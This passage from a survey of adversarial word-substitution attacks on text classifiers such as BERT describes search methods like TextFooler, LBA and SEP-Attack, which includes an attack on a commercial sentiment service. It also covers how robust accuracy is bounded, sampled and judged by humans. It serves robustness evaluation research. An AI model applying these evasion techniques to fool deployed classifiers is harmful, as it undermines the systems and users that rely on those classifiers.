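With white-box access, an attacker can estimate the effect of many swaps without submitting them. If e_i is the embedding of the present word and e′ that of a candidate, the change in an output F is approximately

ΔF ≈ (e′ − e_i) · ∂F/∂e_i.

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient at every position, and scoring each candidate then takes only a multiplication. But the approximation is reliable only for small changes, and replacing one word's embedding with another's is a large change. When Ren and colleagues used this formula to choose synonyms, the IMDB network kept 37.43% accuracy, compared with 10.00% when they tried the synonyms on the network and replaced words in reading order.

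An attack can also use gradients only to rank the words, then choose substitutes by querying the classifier. Yoo and colleagues ranked each word by the size of the loss gradient at its embedding, which saved the one query per word that deletion requires. On Rotten Tomatoes sentences with HowNet, the attack succeeded 56.6% of the time with 46 queries, a slightly higher success rate and slightly fewer queries than with deletion. On Yelp it succeeded only 77.6% of the time, against 91.9% for deletion. Full access to the network therefore didn't make the attack stronger, at least when the attacker used it this way.

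### Hard-label search

Hard-label attacks have no scores for ranking words, so they usually start from a heavily altered text that the classifier already gets wrong. To find one, they replace words with random synonyms until the label changes. They then restore original words one by one, undoing any restoration that brings back the correct label.

In the example, suppose that only texts with both "stirring" and "amusing" receive the wrong label. A random start might replace "film" with "picture", "funny" with "amusing" and "moving" with "stirring", which makes the label negative. Restoring "film" leaves the label negative, so the attacker keeps the original word. Restoring either of the other words makes the label positive again, so both of those swaps remain. After six queries the attacker has "a stirring and amusing film", which TextFooler missed with 12 queries and full access to the probabilities.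 This takes some luck, since only one random start in four would pick both "stirring" and "amusing".

The starting text often differs from the original in far more words than necessary, and the attack uses most of its queries to bring it closer to the original. Maheshwary and colleagues use a genetic algorithm for this stage. Later attacks such as TextHoaxer and LeapAttack use only the predicted labels to estimate which direction in the embedding space moves the text towards the original without restoring the correct label. *PivotAttack* starts from the original text instead and looks for the "pivot words" that keep the prediction from changing, so it doesn't have to undo a large number of unnecessary changes.

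Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, object that most repair methods are still greedy, because they settle one position and move on. Their attack, whose name stands for low-query budget attack, repeatedly picks one of the altered positions at random and proposes another synonym for it. It can return to the same position later. Before spending a query, the attack compares the proposal x′ with the current text x* and computes an acceptance rate,

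α = min(1, [π(x′) g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) g(x′ | x*)]).

This rule comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The factor g depends on similarity to the original. The factor π is the product of two scores. The first is higher for positions that have often been changed in successful texts. The second measures quality, with half its weight on changing fewer words, a quarter on similarity, and the rest on grammar and fluency. The attacker can compute all of this without the classifier, so only accepted proposals require queries.

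### The same constraints for both searches

TextFooler beat the genetic attack in the published IMDB results, 99.7% to 97.0%, because its constraints were looser. Morris and colleagues showed this by running both searches against BERT on 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes sentences, under TextFooler's constraints and under the strict ones of TFAdjusted. TFAdjusted requires a word cosine of at least 0.9, a sentence cosine of at least 0.98 and no new grammatical errors.

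| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Average queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy | 91.1% | 77 | 18.9% |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 | 17.2% |
| TFAdjusted | Greedy | 10.6% | 27 | 11.1% |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 | 11.0% |

The constraints affected the attack's success rate much more than the choice of search did. Genetic search raised the success rate by 3.9 points over greedy search under the loose constraints, using about 42 times as many queries, and by 1.4 points under the strict ones, using about 164 times as many. Tightening the constraints lowered the success rate of both searches by more than 80 points.

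### Success and the query budget

Most early experiments let the attack run until it succeeded or had nothing left to try. The owner of a commercial service may charge for each request or block a user who sends hundreds of nearly identical texts, so many recent attacks work within a fixed number of queries per text. Guo and colleagues set three query limits for each dataset and attacked BERT on 500 texts. All the hard-label attacks they tested begin with the same random procedure, which determines whether the label changes. These attacks therefore have the same success rate and differ only in how well they restore the text afterwards.

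| Measure | AG News, 100 queries | 200 | 300 | IMDB, 400 queries | 700 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, TextFooler | 16.1% | 36.2% | 55.9% | 40.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| Success, hard-label attacks | 78.0% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 87.3% | 88.8% | 93.3% |
| Words changed, TextFooler | 6.3% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Words changed, Maheshwary and colleagues' attack | 39.3% | 35.1% | 29.0% | 22.9% | 19.9% | 18.8% |
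| Words changed, LBA | 14.3% | 13.7% | 12.7% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 3.7% |

On AG News, a classifier appears to withstand 84% of TextFooler's attacks when the budget is 100 queries, but only 44% when it is 300. Ranking the words of an average item takes about 43 queries, and each word can have up to 50 candidate replacements, so a budget of 100 may run out after the attack has tried replacing only one or two words.

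The hard-label attacks succeed more often, despite having less information, because they change many words before they look for the important ones. LBA's advantage over the others comes entirely from the repair. With 100 queries on AG News, it leaves 14.3% of the words changed, compared with 25.4% for TextHoaxer, the next best hard-label attack. TextFooler's figure at that budget is even lower but not comparable, because it covers only the few texts whose label changed after one or two swaps.

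An attacker can send the target even fewer queries by searching on other classifiers. Altered texts do not transfer well by themselves. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled one of two simpler networks, it still classified 88% to 90% of them correctly. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by searching against four surrogates, which are classifiers the attacker controls, and sending only the ten most promising texts to the target.

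Their search minimises the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, taken as a weighted sum over the surrogates. It replaces words until the text's distance from the original reaches 0.2, which is more than the rules allow, and then undoes the least useful replacements until the distance falls to 0.15. This overshoot gives it a chance to correct a poor initial ranking. The attack repeats the search ten times for each of four sets of weights, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. To choose among the resulting texts, it swaps a few of their altered words for close synonyms and prefers texts that still fool the surrogates.

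With ten queries to the target, SEP-Attack succeeded against BERT on 58.8% of AG News items and 99.1% of IMDB reviews. The best of six rival attacks, each allowed 100 queries, reached 40.5% on AG News and 45.4% on IMDB. TextFooler reached only 7.1% on IMDB because it needs more than 200 queries to rank the words of an average review. SEP-Attack also worked against a commercial system, Google Cloud's sentiment service, where it succeeded on 75.3% of 100 Yelp reviews, compared with 37.1% for the best rival.

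The careful choice of weights and final texts contributed little. On AG News, the attack's success rate was 58.8%, compared with 57.3% with random weights and 58.4% without the final selection. Reducing the overshoot limit from 0.2 to 0.175 had a larger effect, lowering the success rate to 50.2%.

Liu and colleagues also don't count any of the work on the surrogates toward the ten queries. That is reasonable for outsiders, who pay for access to the target but not for running models on their own computers. Researchers who test their own classifier can query it as often as their computers allow, so a small budget mainly makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

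## What robust accuracy means and how it is estimated

A classifier may withstand most attacks that are limited to 100 queries and few that can use 1,000. Robust accuracy does not depend on any particular attack, because it covers every text that the attacker could have chosen. For n test texts x_1 to x_n with correct labels y_1 to y_n,

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i 1[f(x′) = y_i for every x′ in B(x_i)].

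Here B(x_i) is the perturbation space of text x_i, and 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A text counts as 0 if the classifier mislabels even one of its variants.

### An upper and a lower bound

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, use this definition but could not compute the value for IMDB, where the median review had 10^31 variants. They measured a bound on either side of it instead:

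certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the classifier still gets right after one particular attack has run. When the attack changes a label, it has found a misclassified member of the perturbation space, so the text counts as 0. When the attack fails, such a member may still exist, so a text that counts as correct may still be vulnerable. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

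Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which a proof shows that the classifier correctly labels every text in the perturbation space. Jia and colleagues obtained their proofs by computing, for each number inside the network, a range that must contain it whichever words the attacker chooses. These ranges are often too wide, so the proof can fail for a robust text. A valid proof never covers a vulnerable text, so certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy.

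Both bounds on robust accuracy were measured on 1,000 IMDB reviews, using a genetic attack for the upper bound. The table gives the results for a small convolutional network.

| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly altered copies of the training texts | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Designed to make proofs succeed | 74.2% | 75.0% |

On these reviews, the robust accuracy of the third network lies within a range of 0.8 points. For the second network, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, and narrowing that range would require a better attack or a better proof method.

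The two bounds must refer to the same perturbation space. In Alzantot and colleagues' original genetic attack, each swap could change which words the attack might use next, and the attack could replace the same word repeatedly. Jia and colleagues instead fixed every substitution set from the original review, so the attack searched the same set of texts that the proofs covered. For the same reason, accuracy under TextFooler is an upper bound on robust accuracy only for perturbation spaces that contain TextFooler's. A classifier's robust accuracy under TFAdjusted's stricter rules could be much higher.

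### Cases where the true value is known

Suppose again that, of the 27 variants of "a moving and funny film", the classifier mislabels only the three that contain both "stirring" and "amusing". Checking every variant finds these three, so the phrase counts as 0 in robust accuracy. The greedy search described earlier missed them, so the phrase counts as 1 in accuracy under attack. If the classifier is robust on four of ten test phrases and the search misses one failure, accuracy under attack is 50%, while robust accuracy is 40%.

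In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) made the same comparison on real sentences by keeping the perturbation spaces small. On SST, they allowed up to three synonym swaps per sentence, which gave at most 5,136 variants. In a separate test, they allowed up to three typing errors, which gave as many as 1.4 million. They ran HotFlip, a gradient-guided attack, and then checked every variant.

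| Training | Synonyms, under attack | Synonyms, all variants | Typing errors, under attack | Typing errors, all variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 69.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial | 76.8% | 74.6% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Designed to make proofs succeed | 77.2% | 76.5% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

With synonyms, the robust accuracy estimated with HotFlip was too high by about two points at most. One of the errors the attack missed came from changing "provides" to "gives" in a positive sentence about a romp "that hollywood too rarely provides". With typing errors, the estimate for the adversarially trained network was 49 points too high. That network appeared the most robust, although its true robust accuracy was far below that of the network trained so that its robustness could be proved. Huang and colleagues had also used HotFlip during adversarial training, so the network had learned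 to resist the attack used to test it.

The gap for synonyms is probably small largely because there are few variants, and it does not indicate how large the gap would be for IMDB reviews with 10^31 variants. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that, for classifiers in general, a result under a fixed attack is relevant only to the extent that we expect the attack to find a failure if one exists.

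### The usual metrics and how they relate

Suppose a researcher attacks a sample of n texts. The classifier gets n₀ of them right before the attack and n₁ right afterwards.

- Clean accuracy on the sample is c = n₀/n.
- Accuracy under attack is a = n₁/n.
- Attack success rate is s = (n₀ − n₁)/n₀, the share of originally correct texts whose label the attack changes.
- Performance drop rate is (c − a)/c, the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes.
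- Average queries is the mean number of queries per text.
- Share of words changed is the number of positions where the altered text differs from the original, divided by the number of words. Researchers usually average it over successful attacks.

Dividing the top and bottom of the success rate by n gives

s = (c − a)/c = 1 − a/c, and so a = c(1 − s).

The success rate and the performance drop rate are therefore equal if both use the same texts and the attack skips those the classifier already misclassified. The success rate excludes these texts so that ordinary errors don't count as successes of the attack, which is the reason given in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021).

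The formula can also be used to check published figures. In their comparison of defences, Li and colleagues report that an undefended BERT classifier on AG News had 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler and that the attack succeeded 79.6% of the time. These figures imply a clean accuracy of 0.191 / (1 − 0.796) = 93.6% on the 1,000 attacked texts, while the published clean accuracy, measured on the full test set, is 94.5%. Combining the full-set figure with the accuracy under attack would give a performance drop rate of 79.8% instead of 79.6%, a small difference in this case.

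A lower attack success rate does not always mean higher accuracy under attack. In the same experiments, TextFooler succeeded against 58.7% of texts with a defence called RanMASK and 58.9% with training on altered texts. Yet accuracy under attack was lower with RanMASK (37.9% compared with 38.6%) because RanMASK had lowered clean accuracy. These differences are too small to rank the two defences, but they show that the order can depend on the metric.

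The average number of queries depends partly on the attack success rate, s. If successful attacks use q₁ queries on average and failed ones use q₀, the overall average is s·q₁ + (1 − s)·q₀. Failed attacks usually use more queries because they try every word. In a hypothetical case where q₁ is 200 and q₀ is 700, reducing the success rate from 80% to 50% raises the overall average from 300 to 450, even though successful attacks use as many queries as before. Averaging over only the successful attacks avoids this effect.

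The average share of words changed leaves out the texts on which the attack failed. Researchers often take a higher average as a sign of robustness because the attack needed more changes to succeed, but a robust network can also have a low average. Jia and colleagues found that the genetic attack on their most robust IMDB network either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed entirely. Such a network could have a lower average than a vulnerable one that misclassifies nearly every review under attack.

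### Combining several attacks

A researcher who runs several attacks could average their results, but the average is a looser bound than the strongest attack gives by itself. It is better to count a text as correct only if the classifier gets it right after every attack:

combined accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i min_k 1[the classifier is right on x_i after attack k].

This combined accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under the strongest single attack, and it is lower whenever another attack succeeds on a text that the strongest one failed to change. Li and colleagues report accuracies of 19.1%, 23.5% and 27.2% for BERT on AG News under TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. The average is 23.3%, but the combined accuracy is at most 19.1%. It could be zero, since the three groups of surviving texts are small enough to have no text in common. Calculating it requires knowing which texts survived each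 attack, and the published totals do not include this.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends this text-by-text count, but notes that the strongest attack alone often comes close to it. The gain from combining attacks depends on using ones that work differently. For image classifiers, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports that attacks with similar overall results may succeed on different inputs. When attacks have different substitution sets or constraints, as TextFooler and BERT-Attack do, the combined figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy over the union of their perturbation spaces.

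Even a combination of attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that high robust accuracy under a standard set of image attacks may come from a strong defence or from weak attacks, and that the set provides no way to tell which. They measure how close each attack comes to the best result from a large pool of attacks on each image. This method can identify an attack that is weak relative to the pool, but it can't detect a weakness that all the attacks in the pool share.

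### Robustness as a function of the number of words changed

The perturbation space can also depend on how many words the attacker may change. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses the L0 distance, the number of positions where two texts differ. Let B_r(x) be the variants of x with at most r changed words. Replacing B(x) with B_r(x) in the definition makes robust accuracy a function of r, which equals clean accuracy at r = 0 and never increases as r grows.

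Each correctly classified text also has a maximum safe radius R, the largest r for which the classifier labels every member of B_r(x) correctly. If an attack succeeds by changing k words, R is at most k − 1. If an exhaustive check finds that every variant with up to r changes is classified correctly, R is at least r. In the example phrase, the classifier labels all seven texts with at most one change correctly, but among the 19 with at most two, it misclassifies "a stirring and amusing film", so R = 1.

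Checking every variant is feasible when r is small. A review with 100 replaceable words and five substitutes for each yields 501 texts with at most one change, 124,251 with at most two and about 20 million with at most three. For the IMDB reviews on which BERT proved robust, Yang and colleagues needed an average of three seconds per review for one change, four minutes for two and 1.8 hours for three. The table gives the share of sampled texts for which BERT classified every variant correctly.

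| Words the attacker may change | Rotten Tomatoes sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| up to 2 | 60.0% | 74.1% |
| up to 3 | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| up to 4 | 32.5% | not tested |

These are exact results for the sampled texts. When Yang and colleagues let an attack change up to a quarter of the words, it succeeded on 89.9% of 1,000 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified correctly. BERT can therefore look fairly robust or almost defenceless on IMDB, depending largely on how many words the attacker may change. Li and colleagues set the limit at 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, or about 13 and 21 words for texts of average length, so each of their accuracies describes robustness at only one limit.

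The curves of two classifiers can also cross, so which one ranks higher can depend on the limit chosen. Scionis and colleagues found that changing how much an attack could alter an image moved 17 defences by at least five places in a ranking of image classifiers. Testing two text classifiers at a single limit cannot show whether they would also change places.

Yang and colleagues also estimated what proportion of a text's variants the classifier gets right. For the example phrase this is 24 of 27, or 89%, although the phrase counts as 0 for robust accuracy. For longer texts they drew N variants at random. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees that the estimate is within ε of the true proportion with probability at least 1 − δ if

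N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.005, N must be at least 4,794, and the experiments used 5,000. For 90.66% of IMDB reviews, BERT classified more than 90% of the variants correctly, yet an attack could find a misclassified variant for nearly as large a share of reviews. BERT usually withstands random synonym swaps but not deliberately chosen ones, so a test with random swaps gives little information about robust accuracy.

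### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Attacking a random sample adds a second source of error. For a measured accuracy p on n texts, the approximate 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.191 and n = 1,000, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.191 × 0.809 / 1,000) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. The accuracy that TextFooler would leave on the full AG News test set therefore probably lies between 16.7% and 21.5%. A larger sample narrows this range but does not account for the failures that TextFooler misses.

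Two defences should face attacks on the same texts, because some texts are easier than others for almost any classifier. Suppose that defence A keeps 320 of 1,000 texts correct and defence B keeps 290. If the researcher drew a separate sample for each, the margin on the difference of 3 points would be about 4 points, and B might really be better. Now suppose that both used the same texts, with 260 correct under both defences, 60 only under A and 30 only under B. The shared results cancel out, and the margin becomes

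1.96 × √(60 + 30 − (60 − 30)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.019,

or 1.9 points. The same difference of 3 points is now larger than the margin. Jia and colleagues used a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to compare their training methods on IMDB.

Neither margin covers differences between training runs. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, trained the RoBERTa network three times on IMDB, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. Under PWWS, the three copies had accuracies of 16.0%, 27.5% and 17.2% on the same 488 reviews. A defence tested on a single training run could therefore appear to gain 11 points without having any effect.

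### Fixed test sets and rerun attacks

Researchers can test a defence by running the attack again on the defended classifier, or by reusing altered texts that an attack made against another classifier. Reusing texts takes far fewer queries, only one per text. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, used fixed alterations because attacks that adapt to each model needed too many queries.

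Si and colleagues compared the two methods by running TextFooler against one undefended BERT classifier and giving the resulting texts to two copies that differed only in their random seed. They then ran TextFooler against each copy.

| BERT classifier | SST-2, fixed texts | SST-2, attack rerun | IMDB, fixed texts | IMDB, attack rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original target | 5.7% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
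| First copy | 45.4% | 3.5% | 76.6% | 1.6% |
| Second copy | 45.8% | 3.0% | 76.2% | 2.5% |

On the fixed texts, retraining with a new random seed appears to add about 40 points of robustness on SST-2 and 73 on IMDB, but rerunning the attacks shows that the retrained copies are as vulnerable as the original. A defended classifier would show the same false gain on the fixed texts, because its training also makes it differ from the original target.

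This happens because an attack keeps only texts that fool its own target, often by a narrow margin. In the example, the original classifier gives "a stirring and amusing film" a 41% probability of being positive. A second classifier might give it 55%, but give only 45% to "a stirring and comical film", which the original classifier labels correctly. Both classifiers are vulnerable on this phrase, but a test set made against the first would contain only the "amusing" version, which the second labels correctly. Si and colleagues found that many earlier evaluations had used such fixed sets, and had to email some researchers to ask which method they had used.

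AdvGLUE, a public test set of altered texts for several GLUE tasks, reduces this problem by including only texts that fooled all three of the classifiers attacked, which were based on BERT and RoBERTa. Wang, Xu and colleagues, who built the set in *Adversarial GLUE*, also removed texts in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in the set only if at least four of them chose the original label.

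On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate was 95.4% before this selection and 9.0% after it. In Wang and colleagues' own breakdown, automatic filters removed about 60% to 80% of the altered texts, either because the texts did not fool all three classifiers or because they had too many changed words. Annotators saw only the rest and rejected more than half of them. Wang and colleagues nevertheless attribute the overall rejection of around 90% of the texts to changed meanings or confused annotators.

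The SST-2 part has 1,420 test examples. Word-level attacks produced 731 of them, including 197 with typing errors, and the rest come from sentence-level changes and human-written tests. None of the tested classifiers was a target when the examples were constructed. BERT scored 33.0%, RoBERTa 58.5% and ALBERT, the best of the six undefended models, 66.8%. Three defences were applied to RoBERTa. FreeLB raised its score to 61.7%, while SMART and InfoBERT lowered it to 50.9% and 47.6%.

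BERT's score is below the 50% expected from guessing, so texts that fool several classifiers do transfer better to new ones. Models similar to the original targets may still be at a disadvantage. The scores don't estimate robust accuracy on SST-2, because AdvGLUE leaves out sentences that the attacks could not alter successfully. A classifier that is robust on most ordinary SST-2 sentences could score poorly on AdvGLUE.

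## Whether altered texts keep their meaning and their label

Accuracy under attack counts every change in the classifier's predicted label as an error. But if the attack has turned praise into criticism, the new label is correct. Researchers usually rely on human judges to tell these cases apart, and the result depends heavily on what they ask the judges.

### Meaning, label and naturalness

A judge can assess whether an altered text means the same as the original, whether it deserves the same label, and whether it looks tampered with, and the answers often differ. In a random sample printed by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler turned a film's "clever bits" into "clever smithereens". The new phrase is odd and means something else, but the reviewer's verdict on the film is the same. In another review, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", which changes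 the meaning, reads badly and no longer sounds like praise. Replacing "good" with "bad" gives a natural text with the opposite label. If the task is to tell modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

An altered text is valid if people give it the same label as the original. Some researchers instead use "valid" to mean that the text keeps its meaning, which is usually stricter. In Alzantot and colleagues' test of their genetic attack, 92.3% of the volunteers' labels matched those of the original texts. When Morris and colleagues asked whether the same attack's changes preserved the meaning, the average answer was 2.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly toward disagreement.

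### Ratings of whole passages

For each attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues drew 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings of each from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers saw the original and altered passages side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, close to "not sure" and below the minimum of 4, "agree", that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

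They blame the higher scores in earlier studies partly on the wording of the question. When asked how similar two passages are, people tend to give a high score to passages that share most of their words, even when one changed word reverses the meaning.

To build TFAdjusted, they fitted TextFooler's thresholds to human answers. They first asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and chose a minimum word cosine of 0.9 from the replies. With that fixed, they generated texts at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 texts at each. On average, people agreed that the meaning survived at 0.98. (This cosine comes from a BERT-based encoder, so it is not comparable with TextFooler's 0.878.)

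| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Morris and colleagues also removed the two thresholds and the grammar checker one at a time to see which stopped the attack.

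| Constraint removed from TFAdjusted | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

Without the word threshold, the success rate on IMDB is slightly higher than TextFooler's, even with the sentence threshold still at 0.98. The sentence threshold has a larger effect on the short Rotten Tomatoes sentences, but the word threshold has the largest effect there too.

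The grammar checker made little difference, and passing it is only weak evidence that a text is grammatical. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) found that the same checker misses most wrong verb forms.

Morris and colleagues tested naturalness separately by asking workers to identify the computer-altered sentences in a shuffled mix of original and altered Rotten Tomatoes sentences. Workers called 57.0% of TextFooler's sentences computer-altered, but also 18.6% of the originals. Their overall accuracy was 69.2% with TextFooler and 58.8% with TFAdjusted, compared with 50% for guessing.

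### From single swaps to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues had workers rate individual word swaps. From each of four attacks they took 100 word pairs, and ten workers rated each pair without context. They took another 100 swaps with an 11-word window of text, and five workers rated each of these. These workers saw the changed word highlighted and rated their agreement with the statement "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree". In a trial run of the word-pair task, many workers had agreed that "good" could replace "bad", so the researchers revised the instructions to explain that two words are not interchangeable just because they fit the same sentence.

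| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Swaps rated above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

The rating for PWWS drops by more than a point once people see the context, as one would expect of an attack that picks synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in 4,140 AG News items. About 20% used a synonym for the sense the word had in the text, while 75% used a synonym for some other sense. They identified the senses with a program, which makes mistakes, but the 20% is not far from the 13% that people accepted.

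Chiang and Lee also looked up the 30 nearest neighbours, in counter-fitted embeddings, of words that TextFooler had replaced. On average, 1.2 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms of the original word in any of its senses, and Chiang and Lee regard most of the others as unsuitable. That judgement seems too strict, because people accepted more of TextFooler's substitutions than of those from PWWS, which takes its substitutes from WordNet.

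Most altered texts contain several swaps. To get from swaps to texts, Hauser and colleagues multiplied. Let v be the share of swaps that people accept and p_k the share of successful texts with k changed words. The share of texts in which every swap is acceptable is then estimated as

Σ_k p_k v^k.

For TextFooler, v is 0.24, so a text with one changed word has a 24% chance of passing, a text with two has a 5.8% chance, and a text with five has less than a 0.1% chance. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on the training sets, only 11% of its altered AG News items and 26% of its altered Yelp reviews had just one or two changed words. They estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful texts preserve the meaning, as do slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and around 1% of BAE's.

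The multiplication assumes that the swaps in a text are independent and equally likely to be acceptable. If they are not, the estimate can be too high or too low. For texts with two swaps each, it gives 0.24² = 5.8%. If half of the texts contain words with good synonyms, so that 48% of their swaps are acceptable, and the other half have no acceptable swaps, the average is still 24%, but 0.5 × 0.48² = 11.5% of the texts pass. Differences within a text have the opposite effect. If the last swap is acceptable 40% of the time and the one before it 8% of the time, the average is again 24%, but only 3.2% of the texts pass. Hauser and colleagues expect this second pattern, because three of the four attacks choose the mildest swap that changes the label once such a swap is available. They also suspect that people judge swaps more harshly as the number of changes grows.

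A text can't pass more often than its average swap does, however strongly its swaps depend on one another. If that average is about the same for texts with few and many changes, at most 24% of TextFooler's texts pass. The 24% comes from only 100 swaps and has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

The estimate also depends on the threshold. If people must "agree" (6) rather than "somewhat agree" (5), v falls from 0.24 to 0.12. This halves the pass rate for texts with one swapped word and quarters it for texts with two, so the 4% estimate drops to about 2% or less. The exact percentages are unreliable, but under any of these assumptions, most of the successful texts contain at least one swap that changes the meaning.

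### Whether people still give the same label

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine attacks on classifiers based on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and questioned 378 adults about film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Participants saw original and altered texts one at a time, labelled each as positive or negative, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. They then compared other altered texts with their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

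| Texts | Given the correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | not applicable |
| IGA, a genetic attack | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov, a greedy attack | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA, a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
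| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO, the swarm search | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE, which uses a masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |

People mislabel some of the original texts too, so the attack does not cause every disagreement. With two classes, suppose people mislabel a share e of texts regardless of the attack, and a share u of the altered texts really keep their label. The share of answers matching the original label is then u(1 − e) + (1 − u)e. With e = 0.1122, as for the originals, the overall 71.86% implies that u is about 78%. For TextFooler u is about 96%, and for BAE it is 57%. Using the same e for altered texts favours the classifier, because participants found these texts less clear than the originals (2.60 against 3.44 out of 4) and probably guessed more often.

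BAE's altered texts looked less suspicious than TextFooler's, but people gave them the original label barely more often than the 50% expected by chance. This fits BAE's tendency to propose antonyms that suit the sentence. People chose the correct label 55% to 71% of the time for the three attacks that use masked language models, and about 85% of the time for TextFooler and FGA, which both use counter-fitted vectors.

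People give TextFooler's texts the correct label 85.9% of the time, yet only about 4% of the texts preserve the meaning. Most of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. A sentiment label records only whether a review is favourable, and the reviewer has usually expressed that more than once, so a substitution can change the meaning without changing the label. The altered phrase "clever smithereens", for example, fails the meaning test of Hauser and colleagues but passes the label test of Dyrmishi and colleagues. Hauser and colleagues also reject a whole text if one substitution is bad, whereas a reader judging only the sentiment can ignore an odd word.

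Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts with between a few per cent and 40% of the words changed. Texts with more changes looked more suspicious and preserved less of the meaning, but the share of words changed had no detectable effect on whether people chose the correct label. Multiplying a per-word rate may therefore be reasonable for meaning, but it would predict a steep fall in correct labels that did not occur. Because the researchers chose texts to cover this range, the percentages in the table are not what an attack would produce without that selection.

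### Attacks that change one word

Many successful attacks change only a single word, so heavy rewriting cannot explain all of the attacks' success. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found that 17.0% of TextFooler's successful attacks against BERT on AG News changed a single word, as did 49.2% on Rotten Tomatoes. They then designed SP-Attack, which never changes more than one word.

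The flip capability κ(w) of a word w is the share of correctly classified training texts in which replacing some single word with w changes the classifier's prediction. The classifier's robustness to single-word changes, ρ, is 1 minus the average of κ over the vocabulary. For BERT, ρ was 90.9% on AG News and 83.8% on Rotten Tomatoes, so a word could, on average, change the prediction for 9.1% of the news items and 16.2% of the film sentences. Each of the 0.1% of words with the highest κ could change the prediction for at least 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the film sentences.

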